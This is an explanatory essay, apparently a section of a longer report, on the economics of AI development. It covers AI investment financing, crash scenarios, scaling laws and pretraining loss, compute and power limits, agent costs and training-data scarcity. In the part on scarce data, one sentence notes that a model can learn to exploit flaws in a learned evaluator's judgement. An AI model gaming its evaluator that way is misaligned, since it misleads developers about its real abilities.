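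*Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, called the rise in AI investment "not particularly large by historical standards". It put the rise at around 1% of American GDP, half the size of the 1990s rise in IT investment. Japan's commercial property boom in the 1980s and Australia's later mining boom were each more than five times as large relative to GDP.

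The two assessments are compatible because the BIS economists measured spending up to mid-2025, while Van Nieuwerburgh projected spending to 2032. Epoch AI, which counts only computer spending above the earlier trend, put AI infrastructure investment at about 0.8% of GDP in early 2026. Most of the spending in the projected record boom has therefore not happened yet, and investors can still decline to fund it.

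For now, planned capital spending keeps rising. Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon expect to spend a combined $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). The research firm TrendForce, cited in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, forecasts that nine American and Chinese cloud companies will spend $957 billion in 2026, about twice their 2025 total, and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027.

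### From cash flow to borrowing

In the third quarter of 2025, the largest American technology companies spent more on capital investment than they earned from operations, according to Liberty Street Economics' *AI’s Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's blog. That had never happened before. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the five biggest spenders to do the same over 2026 as a whole. S&P Global expects six companies to have such a shortfall in both 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029, according to 新浪网's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026).

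Hyperscalers fill part of the gap with bonds, issuing more than $100 billion of them in 2025 by the BIS's count. The cost of insuring such debt against default rose as AI-related borrowing expanded. Aldasoro and colleagues also worry that circular financing, in which a supplier funds the customer that buys its products, could spread losses from one company to the other.

Private credit, or lending by investment funds instead of banks, is growing faster from a smaller base. Aldasoro and colleagues found that such loans to AI-related companies had risen from almost nothing to more than $200 billion, nearly 8% of all private credit. They projected $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a higher forecast from Morgan Stanley, in which private credit would supply about $800 billion of the $2.9 trillion that hyperscalers will need for computing by 2028. More than half of the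 $2.9 trillion would come from outside investors.

Much of this money goes to separate companies that own a data centre and rent it to a hyperscaler. Meta used this arrangement for Hyperion, a two-gigawatt project costing about $30 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh's figures imply a similar cost for the buildings and power supply alone, so the chips presumably cost extra. Meta sold 80% of the project to the private credit firm Blue Owl, and a financing vehicle called Beignet borrowed $27 billion against it. Meta rents the site under five consecutive four-year leases. At the end of each lease, it must either renew or honour a guarantee of the site's remaining value. Accounting rules let Meta keep both obligations off its balance sheet for now.

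Brown (2026) reports in *AI's never-before-seen capital grab* that this flexibility costs Meta more than $5 billion over the life of the deal, because the interest rate is at least one percentage point higher than Meta would have paid on its own bonds. Debt equals 90% of the project's assets, so a 10% fall in their value would wipe out the owners' stake. The project's income is about 1.15 times its debt payments, so if income fell by more than 13%, the project could not pay its lenders in full. According to 许, companies have issued about $1.4 trillion of debt through structures like this, and banks hold roughly half of it.

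These arrangements matter to AGI developers because OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit ratings and could not borrow on this scale alone. They rent computing capacity from hyperscalers, whose credit lenders trust. If lenders became nervous about a hyperscaler, a developer that rents from it could lose access to new data centres, even if the developer's own investors were still keen to fund it.

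Private lenders do not yet seem worried about AI companies. Aldasoro and colleagues found that private credit funds charged AI-related companies 6.2 percentage points above benchmark rates, against 6.1 for other borrowers. Yet AI companies' share prices imply exceptional future profits. The researchers concluded that either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are overestimating the profits. A very wide range of possible outcomes could explain the high share prices, but it would also give lenders reason to charge more, since they lose money when a company fails and don't share in exceptional profits. The comparison is weaker because its "AI" group includes data-analysis and cloud companies that may have little to do with advanced models.

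Investors can also stop funding a technology for reasons unrelated to it. In the 1870s, a financial crisis in Europe led investors to sell American railway bonds, and soon more were for sale than anyone wanted to buy. AI companies now compete for investors' money with the US government, which borrows about $2 trillion a year. Van Nieuwerburgh told reporters that higher interest rates had barely slowed the builders. But he expects them to build too much "sooner or later", after which prices will collapse, as they do in property cycles. He estimates that the planned infrastructure would need about $3.7 trillion in yearly revenue within six years to earn a 10% return.

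### How high prices could justify themselves

The MIT economist Caballero (2026), in *Speculative-Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, built a model in which high share prices cause the investment that later justifies them. In the model, the usual choice between calling high prices a fair reflection of future profits and calling them a bubble is therefore too simple.

The model has two kinds of capital. Conventional capital needs workers to operate it, while AI capital does the workers' tasks. Output is

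Y = A × Kᶜ^α × N^(1−α)

where A is general productivity, Kᶜ is conventional capital, α is a number between 0 and 1, and N is effective labour, meaning people plus AI. In most economic models, each extra machine earns less than the last because there are too few workers to go with it. Here companies can add AI workers as well, so the return on capital stays level while they deploy AI. It starts falling again when they reach a limit on how much AI they can use, which might come from a lack of data or from the difficulty of reorganising their work.

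The model's other main assumption concerns saving. Workers spend all their wages, while the owners of capital save a larger share of their income as they become richer. AI moves income from workers to owners, so total saving rises and owners accept a lower return. Once the economy has settled, that return is

R = ρ ÷ (1 + θW)

where W is the owners' wealth, ρ is their impatience to spend and θ is the value they place on wealth for its own sake. If ρ is 6% and θW is 0.5, then R is 4%. If their wealth doubles, R falls to 3%, and an asset that pays $1 a year forever rises in value from $25 to $33.

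Together, these assumptions can give the economy two stable outcomes. Suppose investors need capital to earn 12% a year when it is scarce, including enough to cover wear and tear, but only 9% when it is plentiful. If capital earns 10% throughout the AI build-up, nobody gains by starting to build, because 10% is less than the 12% they need. But if the large stock of capital already existed, its owners would maintain it, because they would then need only 9%.

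Optimism can move the economy from the first outcome to the second. When investors start to expect the large AI build-up, they bid up share prices immediately, although the data centres will take years to build. A company can then spend $1 billion on a data centre and add more than $1 billion to its market value, so it builds. As AI spreads, owners become richer and save more, and interest rates fall, which justifies the high share prices that started the process. The economy can move from one outcome to the other only if construction responds to share prices neither too slowly nor too quickly.

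A loss of confidence can reverse the process even if the technology hasn't changed. If investors begin to expect failure halfway through, share prices fall and companies stop building. Their existing capital wears out and the economy returns to the outcome with little AI, so the investors' pessimism proves correct.

How much confidence matters depends on how productive AI is. In the example, if capital earned 13% during the build-up, companies would build from the start, and pessimism could not hold the economy at the low outcome. At 8%, no amount of optimism would justify the high prices. Government deficits, lenders' risk premiums and faster obsolescence all raise the return that capital must earn. If they added two points, the required returns would be 14% and 11%, and capital earning 10% would fall short of both. Caballero cites Hyperion's more expensive debt as an example of a lenders'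 risk premium.

Caballero calls this a "possibility argument" and does not estimate whether the American economy meets the conditions. The extra saving comes only after AI has moved a great deal of income from workers to owners, and AI revenue is still at most a few hundred billion dollars in an economy of more than $30 trillion. Until then, interest rates can stay high, and companies have to persuade investors to wait. If competition passes most of the gains to customers as lower prices, the owners' extra saving may never become large enough.

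### What the spending implies about growth

In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) used spending as evidence of what companies expect. They assumed that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle are not destroying value overall, and calculated how much more productive AI must have become to justify the companies' investment.

They started from 2022, when the five companies spent $155 billion. They treated that as just enough to replace equipment that was wearing out at 25% a year, which implies a capital stock of $620 billion. For 2024 to 2027 they put total investment at $2,452 billion. In their model, the amount of capital a company wants rises in proportion to its productivity. If productivity is multiplied by X, total investment over the four years is

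620 × (0.25 + (X − 1) + 0.75X) = 2,452

The first term replaces worn-out equipment in the first year, the second expands the stock, and the third covers three years of wear on the larger stock. Solving the equation gives X ≈ 2.7, so the companies are investing as though the AI sector had become 2.7 times as productive.

The result depends partly on spending that has not happened. The Wachters estimated 2027 spending themselves, at $1,090 billion, because none of the five companies had yet issued formal guidance for that year. If the companies spent half that amount in 2027, X would fall to about 2.2.

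The Wachters then assumed a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030. That gives three scenarios.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | Addition to GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% | $441 billion |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1,186 billion |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3,192 billion |

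The probabilities are an assumption, not a finding. The Wachters chose 50% because it expresses the greatest uncertainty about whether a jump will occur.

The estimate for the years after 2030 is based on the stock market. S&P 500 shares pay dividends of about 1% of their price, so investors who require an 8% return must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. A 2.7-fold jump is a gain of 1.7 times the starting level, so a 4% chance of one each year produces average growth of about 7%. This step is less convincing than the first. It attributes all of the market's expected growth to AI, and it ignores the money companies spend buying back their own shares. Counting that money would lower the growth rate that prices imply.

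In the moderate scenario, investment falls to $441 billion a year, about 60% below the Wachters' estimate for 2027. It falls even though the productivity jump was real and the data centres earn their required return, because once companies have built enough data centres, they only need to replace what wears out. Chip suppliers and builders could therefore suffer a severe slump even if the boom was worthwhile.

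The Wachters acknowledge that managers might be wrong, as they were about fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Companies may also be overspending because each hopes to be one of the few winners. To test this, the Wachters repeated the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied productivity gain ranged from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle. Even on that assumption, each company is betting on a large gain, and at most one of the five can be the only survivor.

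The Wachters' method is of limited use for predicting whether the funding will last, because it assumes that financing adjusts without friction. In Caballero's model, the cost of capital eventually falls because rich owners save more. In the Wachters' model it rises, because people who expect to be richer later save less now, and uncertainty about AI makes them demand a higher return on shares. With moderate risk aversion, once AI dominates the economy, safe interest rates are about half a percentage point higher and the extra return on shares is about three percentage points higher. If the Wachters are right, success in developing AI would make each further step more expensive to finance.

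### What a crash would do to AGI development

Telecoms companies went through a similar boom and crash. In the United States, they raised capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000. Internet traffic kept growing, but much more slowly than the network, and when the sector crashed in 2002 customers were using only 2.7% of the fibre. Several large operators went bankrupt, and capital spending had roughly halved by 2003.

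An AI crash could do more damage to the wider economy. Aldasoro and colleagues found that growth was on average more than one percentage point lower in the year after an investment boom than during it, and that the largest drop followed the dot-com boom. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute considers a scenario in which an AI crash destroys $10 trillion of wealth. Relative to the size of the economy, that loss would be about half as large as the one between 2006 and 2009. A recession would also reduce the advertising and cloud income that hyperscalers could spend on AI.

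People who expect a crash to restore the funding barrier can point to the investment rule p × s × V > C. Discouraged investors would lower their estimate of p, the chance of success, and demand a higher return. In the earlier example, a $10 billion step that paid off after three years had to give users $304 billion of value if investors required a 15% annual return. At 25%, it would have to give them $391 billion.

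However, a crash would also make computing cheaper. If surplus chips halved the cost of the step, the requirement would fall from $391 billion to about $195 billion, below its level before the crash. A developer with cash could then have more reason to train its next model than it has today, provided p had not fallen too far.

That advantage would not last. Optical fibre stays useful for decades, so companies that bought it cheaply after 2002 could build on it for years, but chips age much faster. At the Wachters' depreciation rate of 25% a year, existing chips would fall to 42% of their original value in three years. The buildings and power connections would remain useful, but they account for only about a third of a data centre's cost. Anyone who wanted a larger cluster would have to pay for new chips.

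In a crash, unfinished projects would probably stop first. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a paper on how governments should respond to over-investment, counts more than 3,000 data centres planned or under construction in the United States. Lenders can often withhold money they have not yet paid out, while the owners of a finished data centre will keep renting it out at whatever price they can get. A crash would therefore affect models planned for several years from now more than the next ones.

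The richest companies could still build some new clusters. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together made enough profit in 2024 to pay for four of the $60 billion clusters that 80,000 Hours describes. But they have since committed much of their future cash. According to Wachter and Wachter, the value of leases that Microsoft had signed but that had not yet begun rose from $92.7 billion to $196.6 billion in the nine months to March 2026. The companies' shareholders might also object to new projects after large losses on the old ones.

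Independent developers would have to fund more of their spending from their own income. In Amodei's stylised figures, a model earns enough to fund a successor that costs three times as much, but not one that costs ten times as much. Spending on training grows a thousandfold in three generations if it rises tenfold each time, but takes a little more than six if it only triples. A developer limited to tripling would still make progress, but more slowly. A developer that had signed fixed contracts for future computing, as Anthropic has, would find it harder to slow down and might need to renegotiate them.

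Those who think AGI development would survive a crash also expect governments to step in. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a government guarantee for AI infrastructure, then softened the idea after public criticism (Wheeler, 2025, *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure*). The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* examines more direct support, in which the government would own part of the companies.

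Earlier collapses in AI funding are a reason for doubt, because governments caused several of them. In 1966, an American committee reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and the American government withdrew most of its support. Britain cut university AI research after the mathematician James Lighthill criticised the field in 1973. In the late 1980s, the market for specialised AI computers collapsed when cheaper general-purpose machines matched their performance. The American military reduced its AI funding at about the same time, so public money fell alongside private money instead of replacing it.

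Research continued through these "AI winters", and small groups developed methods for training neural networks that today's models still use. Because those researchers mainly needed salaries and ordinary computers, their experience suggests that research would continue after a crash, but it doesn't suggest that anyone would keep paying for ever larger training runs.

Governments have stronger reasons to help now than they had then. AI products already have paying customers, and American politicians worry about falling behind China. The United States could add the $60 billion cost of a cluster to its yearly deficit of about $2 trillion without much difficulty. Paying for the whole building programme would cost an average of $1.3 trillion a year and increase the deficit by nearly two-thirds. A rescue would be more likely to keep one national project going than to let several competing developers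 expand as fast as they now plan.

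## Whether compute, power and data limit what money can buy

A government that rescued the building programme, or a developer with $250 billion to spend, would still have to turn the money into better models. Each addition of computing power may improve a model less than the one before. Chips and electricity may not be available when the buyer wants them, and developers may run short of training data. Each of these obstacles is an incentive barrier only if a bigger reward would remove it within the period in question.

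### What ten times the compute buys

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. Developers measure how well it predicts using its "loss", also called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The developer gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigns to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. The loss is the average of this value over all the tokens in a test set. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 37% would have a loss of 0.99, and raising that probability to 47% would lower the loss to 0.76.

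A scaling law relates loss to training compute:

L = E + a × T⁻ᵇ

L is the loss, T is the training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. E is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because nobody could predict every word that people write. The rest of the loss is reducible. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent b of about 0.05.

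With that exponent, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 11% (10⁻⁰·⁰⁵ ≈ 0.89), and the next tenfold increase cuts 11% of what is left. Halving the reducible loss would take about a million times the compute (2²⁰). Bengio and colleagues note that such relationships have held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but that they are observed regularities and could break down at larger scales.

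An 11% cut in loss from spending ten times as much can make a model much more useful, because loss is an average over many tokens, most of which are easy to predict. Suppose one token in 100 depends on understanding a difficult problem, and a better model raises the probability of the right answer on those tokens from 10% to 50% but does no better on the other 99. The average loss falls by 0.01 × ln 5, or 0.016, which is less than 2% of a loss of 0.9, but a customer who needs the hard tokens gets the right answer five times as often.

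According to Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for AI developers, the team that built OpenAI's GPT-4.5 argued that a small fall in loss can change a model's behaviour a great deal, because the model has to find more of the structure behind unseen text to predict it better. But Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though it had improved about as much as scaling laws predicted. The commercial risk is that an improvement can match the prediction and still be worth less to customers than it costs.

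### What the next training runs would cost

Bengio and colleagues estimate that the compute used to train leading models has been growing fivefold a year. The table projects the cost of one training run from their starting figure of $500 million. The last column assumes that better hardware cuts the cost of each calculation by a factor of 1.3 every year, the rate given earlier for falling prices.

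| Years after the estimate | Training compute | Cost at constant prices | Cost with cheaper hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 1 | 5 | $2.5 billion | $1.9 billion |
| 2 | 25 | $12.5 billion | $7.4 billion |
| 3 | 125 | $62.5 billion | $28 billion |

Bengio and colleagues expect the next generation to cost $1 billion to $10 billion, which matches the first two years of growth. The third-year figure of $28 billion is about a ninth of what Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together earned in 2024. Three more years at the same pace would bring the cost of one run to about $1.6 trillion. Unless AI income has grown enormously by then, compute cannot keep growing fivefold a year much beyond 2030.

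Developers would run into financial difficulty sooner, because the training run is only part of what they pay for. If a cluster costs ten times as much as one training run on it, as in the 80,000 Hours estimate, the $28 billion run needs a cluster that costs about $280 billion. Developers also spend most of their compute budgets on research and development, so the final run is not their largest compute expense.

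Under the scaling law, 125 times the compute would cut reducible loss by about 21%. If better algorithms also made training three times as efficient each year, the effective increase in compute over three years would be 125 × 27, or 3,375 times, and reducible loss would fall by a third. Even then, each further improvement in loss would cost more than the last.

### The scaling wall

Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, argued that developers had nearly exhausted what scaling could do and that "scale alone is no longer the path to AGI". The argument rests on an S-shaped curve fitted to models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Shukla anchored the curve to two models and treated a score of 90% as a stand-in for AGI. On this curve, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 12 percentage points for a model trained with 10²⁵ calculations, about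 three points at 10²⁶, and less than one point beyond 10²⁷.

The curve had to flatten because no model can score more than 100%. A model that improves from 90% to 95% has halved its errors, but its score has risen by only five points. A test that models have nearly mastered also cannot measure how much they are improving at harder work, such as the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, where scores have since risen steeply.

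Loss is a better test of whether pretraining has stalled. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the losses of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. All were measured on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which the company had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the ratio could be from four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend.

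overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of the values. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. At the 2026 rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months. At the earlier rate it would take almost three years.

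These figures rule out a limit on progress at the level OpenAI had reached in 2025. But anyone who saw the same chart in 2025 would have had good reason to believe there was one. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later.

In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a mundane explanation for both the plateau and the drop. OpenAI tried for two years to scale up pretraining and failed, then solved the problem in about March 2026 with a model known as Spud, which Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI was catching up with compute and ideas it already had, and the steep drop should end when it has caught up.

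A rough calculation supports this. With an exponent of 0.05 and no irreducible loss, reducing the loss from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 37 times as much effective compute. If 0.4 of the loss is irreducible, it takes about 1,000 times as much. Three years of ordinary growth in compute and algorithms would multiply effective compute by 3,375, which is enough to explain the whole fall since GPT-4 without any acceleration, though the timing of the fall is strange. The exponent for OpenAI's code may differ from 0.05, which would change these numbers a lot.

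Anthropic's record points the same way. On 4 December its chief science officer, Kaplan, who measured the 2020 scaling laws, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was flat. The two companies use different test data, so their loss levels are not comparable. But if Anthropic kept improving through those years, OpenAI's plateau was probably its own engineering problem.

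Some of the plateau may also come from the way OpenAI measured it. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so progress in those years would look smaller than it was unless OpenAI corrected for the change. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of unseen code is small.

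Pretraining loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to good results. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that when their loss stays the same, open-weight reasoning models improve about half as fast as the best open-weight models do overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If pretraining stopped producing gains, progress would therefore slow but not end, at least while reinforcement learning kept working.

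Epoch AI's and METR's capability indexes show no break in trend to match the 2026 acceleration, which is evidence against reading it as a sevenfold improvement in the product. METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, which would let scores rise while loss barely moves.

Raschka wants to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute instead of dates. Investors should want that chart too, because a plot against dates doesn't show how much each improvement cost. On present evidence, diminishing returns have made progress more expensive but have not stopped it. They become an incentive barrier if the cost of each improvement grows faster than its value, which seems to have happened with GPT-4.5.

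### Chips and electricity

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ calculations, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by the end of the decade if developers were willing to pay for it. Electricity was the tightest limit, followed by chip supply. The run would need about six gigawatts, and Epoch expected the largest single site to have between one and five, so a developer would probably have to link several sites. Bengio and colleagues, citing analyses of this kind, also think compute per model could keep growing at its present rate until about 2030.

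Six gigawatts looks less remote now that construction has grown. Goldman Sachs expects companies to add more than three times that much AI capacity in 2026 alone, though it will be split among several companies and most of it will serve customers. At Van Nieuwerburgh's price of $41 billion a gigawatt, a developer that wanted six gigawatts for itself would pay about $246 billion, nearly as much as the combined 2024 profits of Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Money could therefore limit a developer at that scale before the national power supply did.

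Expensive electricity would not deter developers. A one-gigawatt data centre running all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, which would cost about $700 million at $80 per megawatt-hour. If the price tripled, the owner would pay another $1.4 billion a year, but Goldman expects a gigawatt to bring in $11.6 billion in yearly revenue. AI companies can therefore outbid most other users of electricity.

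Waiting for electricity costs a data centre much more than the electricity itself. Computing equipment accounts for about two-thirds of the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre, or $27 billion. If that equipment loses its value over five years, each year it waits for a power connection wastes more than $5 billion. The owner would therefore gladly pay several times the normal price of electricity for power from gas turbines or batteries. So money can overcome much of the power shortage, but power stations and transmission lines still take years to build, and residents and regulators may refuse them at any price.

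Chips are harder to buy quickly. A developer that pays more can get chips that would have gone to other buyers, but the industry can't produce more until someone builds another factory. Suppose a developer uses 5% of the world's AI chips for its largest training run and wants five times as much compute each year, while world supply grows by 50% a year. It would need 17% of the supply after one year, 56% after two and 185% after three. A rich developer can escape a chip shortage for a while by taking a larger share, but that leaves fewer chips for the rest of the industry.

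The 50% growth rate is an estimate from 80,000 Hours. Part of that growth would come from better chip designs, and the rest would depend on ASML's lithography machines. The supply of those machines is a physical limit in the short run. Over five or ten years it is partly an incentive barrier, but for ASML rather than for AI developers. ASML and its suppliers will expand only if they expect demand to last long enough to repay the investment. If they expect a crash, they have good reason to stay small, however much developers offer for next year's chips.

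### What an agent costs to run

Scarce chips also affect the use of finished models. An agent that works for ten hours can cost far more than ten times as much as one that works for an hour, whereas a person's pay would rise only tenfold.

One cause is that an agent normally adds the result of each step to its record of the job, then rereads the whole record before the next step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, an agent reads 110,000 tokens over ten steps and 10.1 million over 100. At $10 per million input tokens, the price of Claude Fable 5.1, the cost rises 92-fold, from $1.10 to $101. Developers reduce this by storing the results of earlier reading. If they charge a tenth of the normal price for text the model has already processed, the two jobs cost $0.29 and $11.90, still a 41-fold increase. An agent can also replace its record with a summary, but it may lose something it needs later.

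Failures add further to the cost of long jobs. Suppose that the agent in the earlier example, which gets each step right 90% of the time, has twenty steps to complete and each is an hour's work. If nobody notices a mistake until the end, the agent needs about eight attempts on average, or 164 hours of work. If someone can check the work every hour and send back only the hour that failed, it needs about 22 hours. The cost of long jobs therefore depends heavily on how early a person or program can detect mistakes.

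People arguing about agents' costs often confuse spending more because tasks are larger with spending more compute on the same task. A forum post from early 2026, *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, makes this distinction in its title. An agent that costs twice as much for a task twice as long is no worse value than before. But if a developer gets a higher score by making the model think ten times longer about the same task, the agent has become more expensive compared with a person.

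Ord, who has argued that costs are rising too fast, replied that both patterns appear in the data for a single model. At first, extra compute helps more than expected. On his rough reading of a chart, the length of task a model can manage may grow as the fifth power of compute, so doubling the compute would allow a task 32 times as long. Beyond some point, more compute helps very little. A record for the longest task a model has completed may come from this expensive end of the range, where no ordinary customer would choose to run it.

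Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* is more optimistic. A comment below it suggests checking whether the cost of running models doubles faster than the length of the tasks they can manage. The task length METR measures has been doubling about every four months, or eightfold a year. If the cost of the longest task also doubled every four months, an hour of work would still cost the same. If it doubled every three months, it would rise sixteenfold a year, and the price of an hour's work would double each year.

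How cheap an AI has to be depends on what one wants from it. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders listed ten conditions that would all have to be met for AGI to transform the economy by 2043, and multiplied their probabilities to get 0.4%. One condition was that an AI able to do a person's work must run for less than $25 an hour. They gave it a 16% chance, assuming the earlier conditions were met, which was the lowest of the ten probabilities.

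Agents may already meet that price on some work. The earlier upper estimate of $363 for an acceptable project in the Remote Labor Index comes to under $13 for each hour a freelancer would have needed, compared with the freelancers' rate of about $22. The estimate excludes the client's time for checking and covers only the kinds of project in the index. Even so, the cost is far lower than one would expect from a 16% chance by 2043.

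The $25 threshold also makes more sense as a test of whether AI could replace most workers than as a test of AGI. A system that could do nearly all cognitive work for $1,000 an hour would still be AGI, and its owner could use it on problems where an hour of its work is worth more than that. If running costs fell fourfold a year, the conservative rate that Genewein and colleagues use, the system would cost $25 an hour in less than three years.

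Even at $25 an hour, AI workers would be scarce at first. An AI working around the clock at that rate brings in $219,000 a year. At Goldman's target of $11.6 billion a year per gigawatt, each gigawatt would support about 53,000 such AIs, equivalent to 232,000 people working 2,000 hours a year. All the capacity Goldman expects companies to add from 2026 to 2028, 112 gigawatts, would do the work of 26 million people. By comparison, the world's white-collar wage bill of $25 trillion would pay for 500 million people at the same hourly rate. For some years, then, AGI could be profitable to run but too scarce to replace most office workers. That scarcity would let its owner charge more than $25 an hour.

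High running costs can create an incentive barrier for particular uses, because a developer will not sell an agent for a job that a person does more cheaply. But costs keep falling, so this barrier usually delays a use by a few years.

### Running out of text

Larger models need more training text. The standard rule for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of compute is to increase model size and training text in the same proportion. The amount of text then grows with the square root of compute, so 125 times the compute needs about 11 times the text. Many developers use far more text than the rule requires, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run than a large one. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, say that leading models train on up to 100 times as much data as the rule requires.

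In 2022, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that developers would exhaust the stock of high-quality text before 2026. In 2024 they moved the date to between 2026 and 2032, after evidence that models learn well from carefully filtered web pages and can train on the same text several times. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the public internet holds about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, and say that training sets are already close to that size. Jones thought in 2020 that a determined company could collect the same amount.

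Training on video is one way around the limited supply of text. Bengio and colleagues estimate that video could supply another 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ tokens, at least 100 times as many as text. But a model learns much less from a frame of video than from a paragraph, and researchers would need better methods for training on video.

Developers may gain more by improving the text they already have. Patel (the podcaster who interviewed Amodei) and Han tested this with small models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published method for building a model and a public collection of training text. They then trained models on combinations of the two and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. Better text reduced the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12, compared with 3.7 for better model designs. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so a developer could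 benefit from one without the other.

The 2019 collection contained only about 9 billion tokens, from pages that Reddit users had recommended. Later collections drew on the whole web and used trained filters to pick out the pages that improved models most. Developers can pay for such improvements. But the largest runs in the experiment used 10¹⁹ calculations, about two million times fewer than GPT-4, and Patel and Han warn that the results may not carry over to larger models, which have more room for lower-quality material. They also think the main value of better designs may have been to make very large training runs possible, which a test on small models would not show.

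If the gains do come mostly from data, a shortage would matter more than the scaling law suggests, because filtering can improve a fixed stock of text only so much. Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic data (text that models generate for training) can enlarge the stock without making models worse, but they say they have no particular reason to expect this to fail.

### Where data are still scarce

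Synthetic data work best when a computer can check the answers. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of mathematics problem once in 100 attempts, and each attempt takes 10,000 tokens. It generates a million tokens, on average, for each correct solution, which costs $10 if the price is $10 per million tokens. The developer has replaced scarce human text with computation, so getting more data means paying for more compute.

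The same method is extremely expensive when a person has to check each attempt. If a lawyer charged $200 to judge each of 100 attempts at a legal strategy, one good example would cost $20,000. A million examples would cost $20 billion, possibly more than the training run. The developer would do better to pay the lawyer to write a good example, or to train a second model to imitate the lawyer's judgement. But a model can learn to exploit flaws in the second model's judgement, and the Center for AI Safety's automated evaluator already scored GPT-5.5 far too highly.

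Developers will need less of this expensive data if skills learned in one field carry over to others. If a model that learns to reason about mathematics and code also becomes better at law and management, a few thousand examples in each field might be enough. Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about this, and that most of the evidence on reasoning methods still comes from mathematics and programming. If skills carry over poorly, developers will have to pay for training data one occupation at a time, and some occupations will be too small to repay the cost. That would be an incentive barrier, which larger returns could remove.

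Some experience takes time to gather, however much a developer spends. A company needs a year or two of sales to learn whether a new product was a good idea, and a drug company may wait longer for trial results. An AI developer could pay for 1,000 such projects at once and train a model on all the results, but it would still have to wait for the first one to finish.

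## Whether AI progress can finance and accelerate itself

An AI system that could do AI research might find ways round some of these limits, for example by learning more from the same text or by getting the same result from fewer chips. The improved system could then look for the next improvement. If this process were strong enough, progress would speed up even if the developer kept the same number of staff and the same data centres every year. This is self-sustaining acceleration, the most demanding of the four thresholds. A developer that passed it would still have to pay for staff and data centres, but would no longer have to increase that spending.

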